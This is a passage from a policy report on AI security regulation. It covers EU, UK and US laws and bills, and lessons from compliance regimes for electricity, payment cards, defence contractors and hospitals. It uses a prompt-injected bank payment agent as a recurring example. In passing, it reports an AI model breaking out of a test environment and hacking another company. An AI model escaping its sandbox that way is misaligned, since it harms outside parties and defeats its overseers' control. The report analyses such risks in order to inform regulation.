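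| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Controls and reports of exploited flaws | Reports since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| NIS2 (EU) | Controls and incident reports | Through national laws due by October 2024 | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most critical organisations |
| DORA (EU, finance) | Controls, testing and incident reports | Since 17 January 2025 | Set by each country |
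| SB 53 (California) | Published plan and incident reports | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Published plan and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Network and Information Systems Regulations (UK) | Controls and incident reports | Since 2018 | £17 million |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the limit for a large company is the higher of the two. The table's figures are maximums, and a typical fine may be far smaller.

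### European rules for companies that use AI

If the example bank is in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the law that affects its payment agent most broadly. DORA applies to a financial company's computer systems in general, so it covers the agent without mentioning prompt injection. The bank must identify its systems and the risks to them, protect and monitor those systems, and test the important ones at least once a year. Supervisors can also require the largest institutions to hire testers who imitate real attackers, normally every three years.

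DORA also covers banks' suppliers. A bank remains responsible for its security when it rents a model, and its contracts must set out where the supplier handles data and how it will help after an incident. For important functions, the bank must also have the right to inspect the supplier. These rules partly achieve the joint approach that Lam and Seifert recommend. A bank may struggle to negotiate such terms with a frontier developer with thousands of other customers, but its position is stronger because every European bank has to ask for them.

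Banks also have supervisors who visit them regularly. If those visits raise the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, the fine needed to change the bank's budget falls from 15.8 million to about 3.2 million. A law like DORA can therefore have more effect than one with a higher maximum fine and no inspectors, provided the supervisors know how to test an AI agent.

The European rule most likely to stop the forged invoice is in the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which isn't about AI. A bank must normally authenticate the customer before an online payment, using a code tied to the amount and the payee. An AI agent's payment to a stranger's account without this step would usually break the rule. Exceptions include low-risk transfers of up to €500 at banks with very little fraud. A bank that doesn't authenticate the customer bears the customer's loss unless the customer acted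 fraudulently. The directive thus prescribes a control and assigns liability, and the bank can comply without judging how well its model resists injections.

NIS2 applies to large companies in other important sectors, such as health care and energy. It requires proportionate measures in ten areas, including incident handling, staff training and the security of suppliers. Managers must approve the measures and can be personally liable for failures. A hospital that uses AI to read scans must cover that AI in its measures. However, NIS2 has no specific controls for poisoned data or hostile prompts, so a hospital with good general security and poorly tested AI might pass an inspection.

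The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design products securely, provide security updates and, since September 2026, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The act covers AI built into a product and online services the product needs to work, but generally not a chatbot that people visit on the web. Deployers benefit mainly as buyers, because the software they purchase should have fewer known weaknesses.

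Article 15 of the AI Act requires appropriate cybersecurity for high-risk systems and is the rule that deals most directly with attacks on AI, such as data poisoning. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. If the bank builds its own tool for judging creditworthiness, it is the provider. If it buys the tool, the seller has this duty, and the bank has lighter ones, such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping logs. The bank's payment agent is probably not high-risk.

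For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Officials can ask for the documents later, but nobody has to approve the system's security before a bank starts using it. How likely officials are to detect a violation will therefore depend on how many skilled inspectors each country hires.

### The delay to the AI Act

Article 15 was due to apply to credit scoring and similar uses on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Council and the Parliament adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

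Suppose the bank's credit-scoring tool has the same annual costs and risks as its payment agent. The 16-month delay then saves the bank about 2.1 million and raises expected losses to others by about 6.3 million. However, a bank that spent 3.16 million in 2026 without knowing what the standards would say might have had to redo some of the work.

The new dates are useful only if the standards arrive well before them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same criticism of the delay. A company that has seen one deadline move may also expect another postponement and put off spending.

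### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard specifies what a general duty, such as "appropriate" security, requires. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write the standard and, if it is satisfactory, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

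Companies can choose another way to comply, but they have to prove that it is good enough, so even a company that dislikes the contents of a harmonised standard has a reason to follow it. In the earlier calculation, a 5% risk of a mistaken fine doubled the fine needed to make the bank comply. A presumption of conformity reduces that risk, so the same fine has more effect.

A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply only with the requirements that the standard covers. Following a standard on record-keeping, for example, does not help a company show that its model can withstand poisoned data. A company could also follow a weak standard carefully and remain easy to attack, and the presumption would make it harder for the authorities to show that the company had broken the rules.

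The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI systems. In October 2026 they published one, on how providers manage quality. According to the European Parliament, the others, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development that month. A provider preparing for Article 15 of the EU AI Act therefore has no harmonised cybersecurity standard to budget for.

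ETSI's EN 304 223 does not fill this gap. A European standard does not create a presumption of conformity by itself, and the Estonian catalogue does not link this one to any EU law. The Commission also asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to develop standards under the AI Act. A company can still use the standard as evidence that it took security seriously. The Commission should be cautious about giving the current text more legal force, because companies could then gain the presumption while ignoring its recommendations on human oversight and testing.

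### European rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requires effective controls, not just a published promise. But the article does not specify which attackers the protection must stop, so a developer at SL2 and another at SL4 could both call their protection adequate.

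The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists measures such as encrypting model weights, keeping a register of everywhere they are stored, and checking the backgrounds of people with access to them. Developers can use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

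These attackers resemble the ones RAND assigns to SL3, though the code does not require SL3. It also does not specify how skilled an insider the defences must stop, and having to stop sophisticated ones could be expensive. Anthropic, which signed the code, excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 safeguards are meant to stop, and the Commission may have to decide whether such an exclusion is compatible with the code's security goal.

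The code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. Developers therefore don't have to spend money protecting a model from thieves who could download a better one for free. As open models improve, the commitment can stop applying to a model it once covered, so it mostly affects spending on the newest models.

Only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the code as a comparable practical tool, but signing it does not create that presumption. Developers can still use the code to show how they comply, and those that refuse to sign have to demonstrate adequate security in another way.

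The maximum fine is large enough to give a company a financial reason to spend more on security. In the earlier example of a frontier developer, raising security spending from 5.3 million to 19 million would cost about 9.4 million after subtracting the losses the company itself would avoid. If its turnover is 10 billion, the highest possible fine is 300 million. A chance of detection just above 3% would then be enough to justify the extra spending, provided the company believed that the Commission would consider 5.3 million inadequate and impose the maximum fine. Neither is certain, since the Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026.

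### Published plans in California and New York

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law does not set a minimum security level. A developer that promised SL2 and achieved it would comply, while one that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could face a penalty.

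A developer can also weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have done little to stop an amendment like the one Anthropic made to its ASL-3 footnote, but it gives the public a right to an explanation that was previously voluntary. Developers may withhold details that would endanger security. That exception is sensible, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a vague passage refers to a strong defence or a weak one.

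The fine is too small to drive much spending by itself. Even if a violation were certain to be detected, the $1 million fine would be only about a ninth of the $9.4 million that better protection costs the developer in the example. Fines for several violations could add up, and an investigation by the state's attorney general would be embarrassing and expensive. Even so, the law is more likely to make developers keep modest promises than to get them to make ambitious ones.

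After amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their model weights. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, normally 72 hours instead of 15 days.

These reporting duties do not cover the most important event for weight security, the theft of the weights, unless it causes harm. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from a privacy and technology think tank, notes that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm in cases where an earlier federal draft did not. Under SB 53, a theft of weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state until someone got hurt. The EU's code gives its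 signatories five days to report a serious breach in which weights leave the company, even if no one has misused them.

Lawmakers moved towards requiring published plans partly for political reasons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such laws are easier to pass, and the evidence they provide about what developers do could later help a regulator choose a realistic minimum.

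### Britain's general cybersecurity law

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport companies, to manage cyber risks. Lam and Seifert point out that an operator stays responsible even when it delegates the service to another company. For example, an airport could not excuse a failure on the grounds that it had rented the AI involved.

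The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends this system to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers and raises the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules could cover a frontier developer because of its data centres or its importance to an essential service. The bill does not treat training a dangerous model as a reason for regulation, so it does not deliver the separate requirements the government promised for the most powerful AI systems.

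### Proposals in Congress

No federal law in the United States sets general security requirements for frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that have not become law, as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

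| Proposal | Standard | Check | Main sanction or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Power to block a release, civil penalties and liability for models' unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Conditions for approval | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models |

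The duties that Hashim and colleagues describe mostly concern what a model might do, such as harming third parties or automating AI research. Protecting weights from theft is a separate task, since a model could pass every test of its behaviour while stored on a server that criminals can break into. The regulator could create a strong incentive by making adequate security a condition of release, but the weights are already worth stealing when training ends, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling access to it. The SAFE AI Act would partly address this gap by having evaluators test models before internal use as well.

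The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover some cases that involve both safety and security. If a developer's model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the developer would be liable for the damage. That would give developers a financial reason to pay for stronger isolation. The rule would do less about stolen weights, because it covers unintended actions, and a thief who orders a model to attack someone intends the attack.

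The bill is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would include civil penalties and emergency powers. One of its three sponsors is a Republican. Don Beyer, another sponsor, said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so its security duties could become more specific.

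The FRONTIER Act has already changed once. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original with four colleagues in July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, but Trahan has said the two are still talking.

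The White House has tried to strengthen checks on AI developers without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could make it harder for a developer to neglect its security, but only if their instructions cover security and specify a security level to audit against.

Timing is a weakness of the strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, and a developer that waited until then to begin work on SL4 protection would finish in 2030 or 2031. To protect the next few generations of models, a law would have to set its security level, and perhaps pay for some of the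 construction, well before the first inspection.

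## What security rules achieved in other industries

The oldest security rules for frontier developers have applied for less than two years, so there is almost no record to judge them by. Electricity companies, hospitals, shops and defence contractors have worked under security rules for much longer. Their experience shows fairly well how often companies comply and why rules fail, but there is much less evidence on how many attacks the rules prevented.

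### RAND's comparison of American regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied American compliance regimes before proposing their four arrangements for frontier developers. A compliance regime is a set of security requirements plus the body that runs it, the checks and the penalties. They count seven regimes but list eight: the rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, defence contractors with other sensitive information, cloud services sold to federal agencies, health records and payment cards. A later comparison leaves out cloud services, which may explain the count of seven.

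The rules for electricity and payment cards address the risk that one careless company will endanger everyone connected to it. The rules for reactors and chemical plants aim to prevent disasters that would mostly hurt outsiders. The other rules protect sensitive data that belongs to patients or the government. AI security raises all of these problems. Banks that rent the same model share its weaknesses, a stolen frontier model could be used to harm outsiders, and federal agencies put their own data into commercial models.

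The study is more useful as a description of these regimes than as a measure of their effects. Mitch and colleagues chose cases for their variety, looked mainly at the United States, and relied largely on government audits and other documents. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, but mostly about what help AI developers might need. Some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration, and few interviewees worked for an AI developer at the time.

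### Four parts of a working regime

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs four things, and that companies comply less when any of them is weak:

| Element | What it includes | A case where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | Legal powers, money and skilled staff | The number of investigators for health records fell 30% between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose |
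| Security requirements | Clear, current expectations | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years |
| Verification | Audits, reports, scans and inspections | Some scanners that check the security of card payments missed known flaws, so insecure companies got certificates |
| Enforcement | Fines, loss of a licence or contract, bad publicity | Before 2005, the electricity industry's standards body could not punish companies that ignored its standards |

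HIPAA, the American law that protects health records, covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had 60 people to investigate them. If each inspected one organisation a week for 50 weeks, they would reach 3,000 a year, or about 0.3%. If the example bank had the same chance of being caught without its payment controls, it would ignore any fine below about $527 million. The largest HIPAA settlement was the $16 million that the insurer Anthem paid in 2018, about 20 cents for each of the almost 79 million people whose records hackers stole.

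The health department mainly investigates organisations that report breaches, especially large ones, or attract complaints, so it finds many weaknesses only after patients' data has been exposed. For years it otherwise relied mainly on organisations' own assessments. When it audited a sample without waiting for complaints, many of the organisations lacked basic safeguards.

A slow approval process can also make security worse. Federal agencies may only use cloud services authorised under a programme called FedRAMP. FedRAMP could not keep up with the applications, and some agencies used unauthorised services. An AI approval scheme with too few staff could have the same result, especially if unapproved models are much better than approved ones.

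The security rules for chemical plants covered only sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. They set 18 security objectives and let each plant propose how to meet them. Checks under the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to chemical facilities. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, and the agency that ran it lost its power to enforce the rules. A company deciding whether to spend several years building better defences has to consider that the requirement may disappear before it finishes.

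The four elements make a sensible checklist, but Mitch and colleagues did not test it statistically. Every regime had all four to some extent, and the study has no common measure of breaches for comparing strong and weak regimes. An auditor's finding that hospitals lacked safeguards and that few inspectors visited them does not establish how many more hospitals would have complied with twice as many inspectors.

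### Electricity standards with the force of law

In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and NERC asked Congress for the power to enforce them. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after a larger blackout.

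Industry specialists still draft the standards, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve them, and companies must then comply. The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover security, apply to 1,492 organisations in the United States, according to PolicyRisk.

Companies often break these rules. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance in 2025, while the most-violated operations and planning standard accounted for 89. The security cases amount to more than one for every two organisations. Yet Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* reports that most of the organisations' security processes met the requirements in FERC staff's audits for fiscal year 2025.

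Both findings can be true because many CIP requirements are prescriptive and a large company must apply them to thousands of devices. For example, companies must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, so a check on day 36 is a violation. Many violations can result from strict rules and careful record-keeping as well as from poor security.

In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 CIP violations, or about $79,000 each, without naming the company in the public notice. Since 2020, NERC and FERC have kept the details of CIP penalties confidential because attackers could use them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it spares companies the embarrassment of a public fine, and outsiders can no longer judge whether the fines are large enough to change a company's security budget.

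The number of reported attacks is also weak evidence of whether the rules work. Companies reported only one qualifying cybersecurity incident under the CIP reporting standard in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026), and the industry's information-sharing centre received fewer incident reports than in any other year on record. Good defences could explain this, but so could a narrow definition of an incident or undetected intrusions.

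The standards also change slowly. In October 2022 NERC published a review of the risks from low-impact systems, which have the lightest security requirements even though attackers could use many of them together in one attack. FERC proposed approving the resulting standard in September 2025 and issued its final rule in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). AI developers released several generations of models in that time. A 2019 federal review also found that the CIP standards did not fully cover the cybersecurity practices that NIST recommends.

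Having the industry draft its own standards is riskier for AI than for electricity. Many power companies serve separate areas and can recover their security costs through regulated prices, so they have little reason to use a standard against each other. Frontier AI developers compete directly, so a developer on the drafting committee could argue for controls that it already has and its rivals lack. The developers could also all agree on weak standards. However, a regulator supervising a handful of frontier developers could inspect each one far more thoroughly than NERC can inspect 1,492 organisations.

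### Payment card rules enforced by contract

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard, but a shop that takes cards has little choice but to follow it. The shop needs a contract with a bank to process its payments, and the bank's contract with the card network requires the bank to make the shop comply. After a breach, the network can charge the bank, which passes the charge on to the shop. When hackers broke into the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million. Genesco had to reimburse the banks and sued Visa to recover the money.

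Even so, many companies do not stay compliant. In Verizon's 2015 report on the standard, 80% of organisations failed an assessment held between their yearly ones, according to Digital Transactions. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports Verizon's finding that the share of organisations in full compliance reached 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019. Verizon's figure rose to 43.4% in 2020. Verizon sells compliance services, and its data come from organisations that assessors had visited, which may differ from those not assessed.

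Full compliance is a strict measure because a company misses it by failing a single requirement. If a company had a 90% chance of meeting each of PCI DSS's 12 main requirements, independently of the others, it would have a 28% chance of meeting them all. With a 95% chance for each, it would have a 54% chance. The fall in full compliance from 55.4% to 27.9% could therefore reflect a modest decline across many controls. The card industry also revises the standard regularly, so companies may fail because it has become stricter.

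A company can also pass a PCI assessment and still be breached soon afterwards. The retailer Target was certified in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it later that year. Verizon warned in its 2015 report that an assessment proves compliance only at the time it is done, and only for the sites, devices and systems that the assessor sampled. The problem has persisted, and in Verizon's *2024 payment security report key insights* (2024), only about half of the surveyed organisations could sustain regular testing of their networks and applications.

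Compliance checks can be poor. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an imitation online shop with known flaws and hired six approved scanning services to test it. Five of the six did not meet the industry's guidelines for scanners. The researchers also found that 86% of 1,203 real shopping sites had at least one flaw for which they should have lost their compliant status. Companies pay for their own scans and want to pass, so a scanning service that finds more problems may lose business. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor would give that auditor the same incentive.

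Card networks have power over shops because few shops can survive without accepting cards. Frontier developers have some similar power over deployers. The company that supplies the example bank's model could forbid the bank from using it for payments until the bank showed that customers had to confirm every new payee. But the developer has less reason to insist than a card network does. Card networks depend on people trusting cards, and the banks in the system bear much of the cost of fraud, while a model developer may lose very little when a customer's agent pays a thief.

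No one has that kind of leverage over the frontier developers themselves. The most plausible candidates are the companies that rent them computing power or sell them chips. But several of these companies also build frontier models or own shares in developers, so they could use security demands to favour one developer over another.

### Defence contractors and the return of self-assessment

Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow 110 security requirements from NIST. The Pentagon at first let contractors declare their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general audited a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently met the requirements. Some lacked multifactor authentication, and some handled known vulnerabilities or protected sensitive information poorly.

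One later case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in 2022 that its true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the official record for almost a year. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle claims that it had misled the government. Liability for false statements can deter such reports, but the government can enforce it only after learning that a report is false.

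The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which independent assessors would check the contractors. Self-assessments began in November 2025. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, about 95% of contractors at the middle of the programme's three levels would need an outside assessment from 10 November 2026.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research suggested the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also cited a shortage of assessors.

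Companies that sell CMMC services disagree about whether a shortage of assessors is holding back certification. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* reports that in spring 2026 only 1,042 of the roughly 76,598 contractors that needed the middle-level certificate had one (1.4%), and attributes this to a lack of assessment appointments. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* estimates that assessors were using only about 8% of their capacity because contractors were not ready. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* also says that assessors were not the obstacle, and that certifications were running about a year ahead of the Pentagon's forecast.

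Both sides may be right, because assessors can sit idle while contractors prepare and still be far too few once everyone applies. ISI put the assessors' total capacity at 1,496 assessments, apparently for a single month. At that rate, certifying the remaining 75,556 contractors would take more than four years, even if all of them were ready. Contractors would have needed certificates only as they competed for new contracts, but many would probably still have had to wait.

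The suspension affects the checks but leaves the security duties in place. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, still requires contractors to meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves every three years. A senior official must confirm compliance every year, and government staff will inspect selected contractors. In Alspach (2026), *CMMC*, managed-service companies and other specialists warned contractors not to conclude that the programme was dead. But the Pentagon is again relying mainly on self-assessment, which its own auditors found inadequate in 2019.

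More than 1,100 organisations and individuals answered the Pentagon's request for comments, and over half of them supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who dislike a rule are more likely to write in, so these responses are weak evidence about whether the rule would have worked. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants a more dynamic scheme that depends less on assessments at a single moment. Universities that do defence research asked for more flexible requirements and more expert help, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026). By late October the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

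Nobody knows whether outside assessment would have reduced thefts from contractors, because so few had been through it. The episode is better evidence of the risk in setting rules too early, because the government wrote the rule and set the deadline before finding out whether companies and assessors could meet it. Requiring a certificate from every large company that deploys AI would risk the same queue, since few people can test AI agents well. The queue would be short for frontier developers, but their assessors would need much rarer skills, such as imitating a foreign state's hackers.

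### Whether the rules reduced harm

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, studied American state laws that require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. States passed these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

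That effect is useful but small. According to the same study, breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws would have reduced overall identity theft by about 2%. The true effect may have been larger. Companies that had to notify customers in California often notified customers elsewhere too, which would have helped people in the comparison states. Warnings may also have made people more likely to notice and report identity theft, which would hide some of the improvement.

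The study cannot separate the effect of better security at companies from that of faster reactions by their customers. If people froze their credit after being notified of a breach, identity theft would fall even if companies' defences stayed the same. By contrast, the public can do very little after learning that someone has stolen a dangerous AI model, so a law requiring developers to disclose the theft of model weights would have to work almost entirely by making developers more careful.

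*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) came closer to testing a security requirement. The US government paid hospitals that attested to using electronic health records in approved ways, which included analysing their security risks. The study matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but the improvement did not continue the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders.

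The early rise in accidents may mean that staff made mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or that the hospitals began noticing mistakes they used to miss. Matching makes the two groups similar in the recorded data, but the hospitals still chose whether and when to attest. The more careful ones may therefore have attested first, as with Cyber Essentials.

A required control can even coincide with more reported losses. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) found no evidence that hospitals using encryption had fewer publicised data losses, and cases involving internal fraud or lost equipment increased. Staff may take less care of a laptop they think is encrypted, but hospitals with more data at risk may also be more likely to buy encryption. The study also counts publicised losses rather than harm, and a stolen laptop does much less harm if nobody can read its contents.

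Better detection makes all such counts hard to interpret. Suppose that hospitals suffer 100 breaches a year, and detect and report 40 of them. A new rule then cuts breaches to 70 but also requires monitoring that detects 80% of them, so hospitals report 56. Reported breaches have risen by 40% while actual breaches have fallen by 30%, and an opponent of the rule could accurately cite the rise as evidence against it.

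Researchers could avoid much of this problem by measuring something that does not depend on what companies notice. A regulator could inspect companies chosen at random, then have the same team of testers try to break into inspected and uninspected companies a year later. If both groups were reasonably large and the testers got into 30% of the inspected companies and 50% of the others, the inspections would very probably have helped. This method would work for banks and hospitals that use AI.

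Counting thefts would not show whether a security rule works for frontier developers, because there are too few developers and successful thefts are rare. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of losing a model's weights in any year. On average, there would be 2.5 thefts over ten years. Even if a new rule did nothing, there would be about a 29% chance of seeing one theft or none in that time. Regulators will have to judge such a rule by how its defences perform in realistic tests, long before there is enough theft data to measure its effect.

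### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues used the older regimes to design their four arrangements, and rated each for security, likely compliance and burden on the industry:

| Model | Who would run it | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers from Congress | High | High | High |
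| Authorisation for federal use | An AI branch of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers and security experts | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low in the summary, moderate in the detailed comparison |
| Self-regulation with public help | The developers, with voluntary government support | Low | Low | Low |

The study gives no scoring method, so others can't reproduce its judgements. It gives two different ratings for the burden of industry certification, which shows how imprecise the judgements are. The ratings also depend on each scheme working roughly as designed. The study rates government-enforced standards "high" for security and compliance, but Congress had also backed the chemical plant rules, and their legal authority still expired.

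Enforced standards rank above federal authorisation for security, even though federal authorisation would require stronger protection for some models. Mitch and colleagues would aim for about SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale under the enforced standards. Federal authorisation would require SL4 for a model that handles law enforcement data and SL5 for one that analyses secret intelligence. The enforced standards rank higher largely because they would cover every developer of high-risk models, whether or not it sells to the government, and because a regulator could compel compliance. Under federal authorisation, a developer could avoid SL5 by refusing secret work. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so the government would have to do without frontier models for that work or waive its own rule.

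FedRAMP and CMMC are the closest precedents for federal authorisation, and they suggest that its "medium" rating for compliance may be generous when agencies badly want the product. Some agencies used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation when approval took too long, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's audit requirement when it feared losing suppliers. The government could be just as reluctant to exclude one of the few companies that make the best AI models.

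Industry certification would lack the contracts that make PCI DSS binding and the federal powers behind NERC. A developer that lost its certificate could still train models, sell them and rent computing power. The main sanction would be publicity, which would influence customers such as banks more than it would deter thieves. But Mitch and colleagues think that developers might more willingly follow rules they had helped to write, and their engineers would probably spot useless requirements sooner than officials would.

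Governments would not need a new law for every security service they offered AI developers, but they would need skilled people. Mitch and colleagues describe a government team that spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network as a foreign state might, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Such a team could find weaknesses that developers' usual testers miss. It would also need time to test developers, and the agency that ran the eight-month test lost some of its red-team staff in early 2025.

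For the enforced standards, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines of $100,000 to $500,000 for moderate violations, up to $10 million for significant ones, and at least $10 million plus a daily penalty for critical ones. With a daily penalty of $5 million, a developer that left a critical weakness open for 30 days after the fines began would owe $160 million, unless a revenue-based cap lowered the total. In the earlier example, better protection cost a developer $9.4 million net, so a 6% chance of owing $160 million would justify the spending.

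However, the regulator would normally fine a developer only if it failed to carry out a corrective plan, which might allow 30 days to fix critical problems and 90 days for moderate ones. Regulators in other industries also usually let companies fix problems before punishing them. This is sensible for a missing patch, but companies that expect a warning first have less reason to fix problems before an inspection.

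That approach also does not suit defences that take years to build. A developer that has not started on SL4 cannot finish it in 90 days, and a regulator is unlikely to fine it $5 million a day for two years or stop it from training models for that long. The regulator would need to set yearly construction targets, such as a working isolated storage system by the end of the first year, and penalise a missed target while the developer still had time to catch up.

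## What mandatory security standards cost companies and competition

Mitch and colleagues rate government-enforced standards as the most burdensome of their four arrangements. They warn that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. Security rules for frontier AI are too new to show whether this happens, so the best evidence comes from comparable rules for other products.

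### What official cost estimates leave out

The costs of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are a rough guide to what mandatory AI security standards might cost deployers. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) put the cost of complying at up to €29 billion, about 2% of the industry's turnover of €1,485 billion. It estimated that the act would reduce businesses' losses from cyber incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year.

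The savings figure is poorly supported. Officials started from a German trade association's survey, which put German companies' annual losses from theft, espionage and sabotage at about €220 billion. They scaled this up to the whole EU and assumed that the act would prevent 20% to 33% of incidents. But the survey also counted sales lost to counterfeit products, and secure software would prevent only some of those losses. In an internal review of an earlier draft, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board called the cost-benefit analysis incomplete and asked how reliable the figures were, especially any from a single source (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2022).

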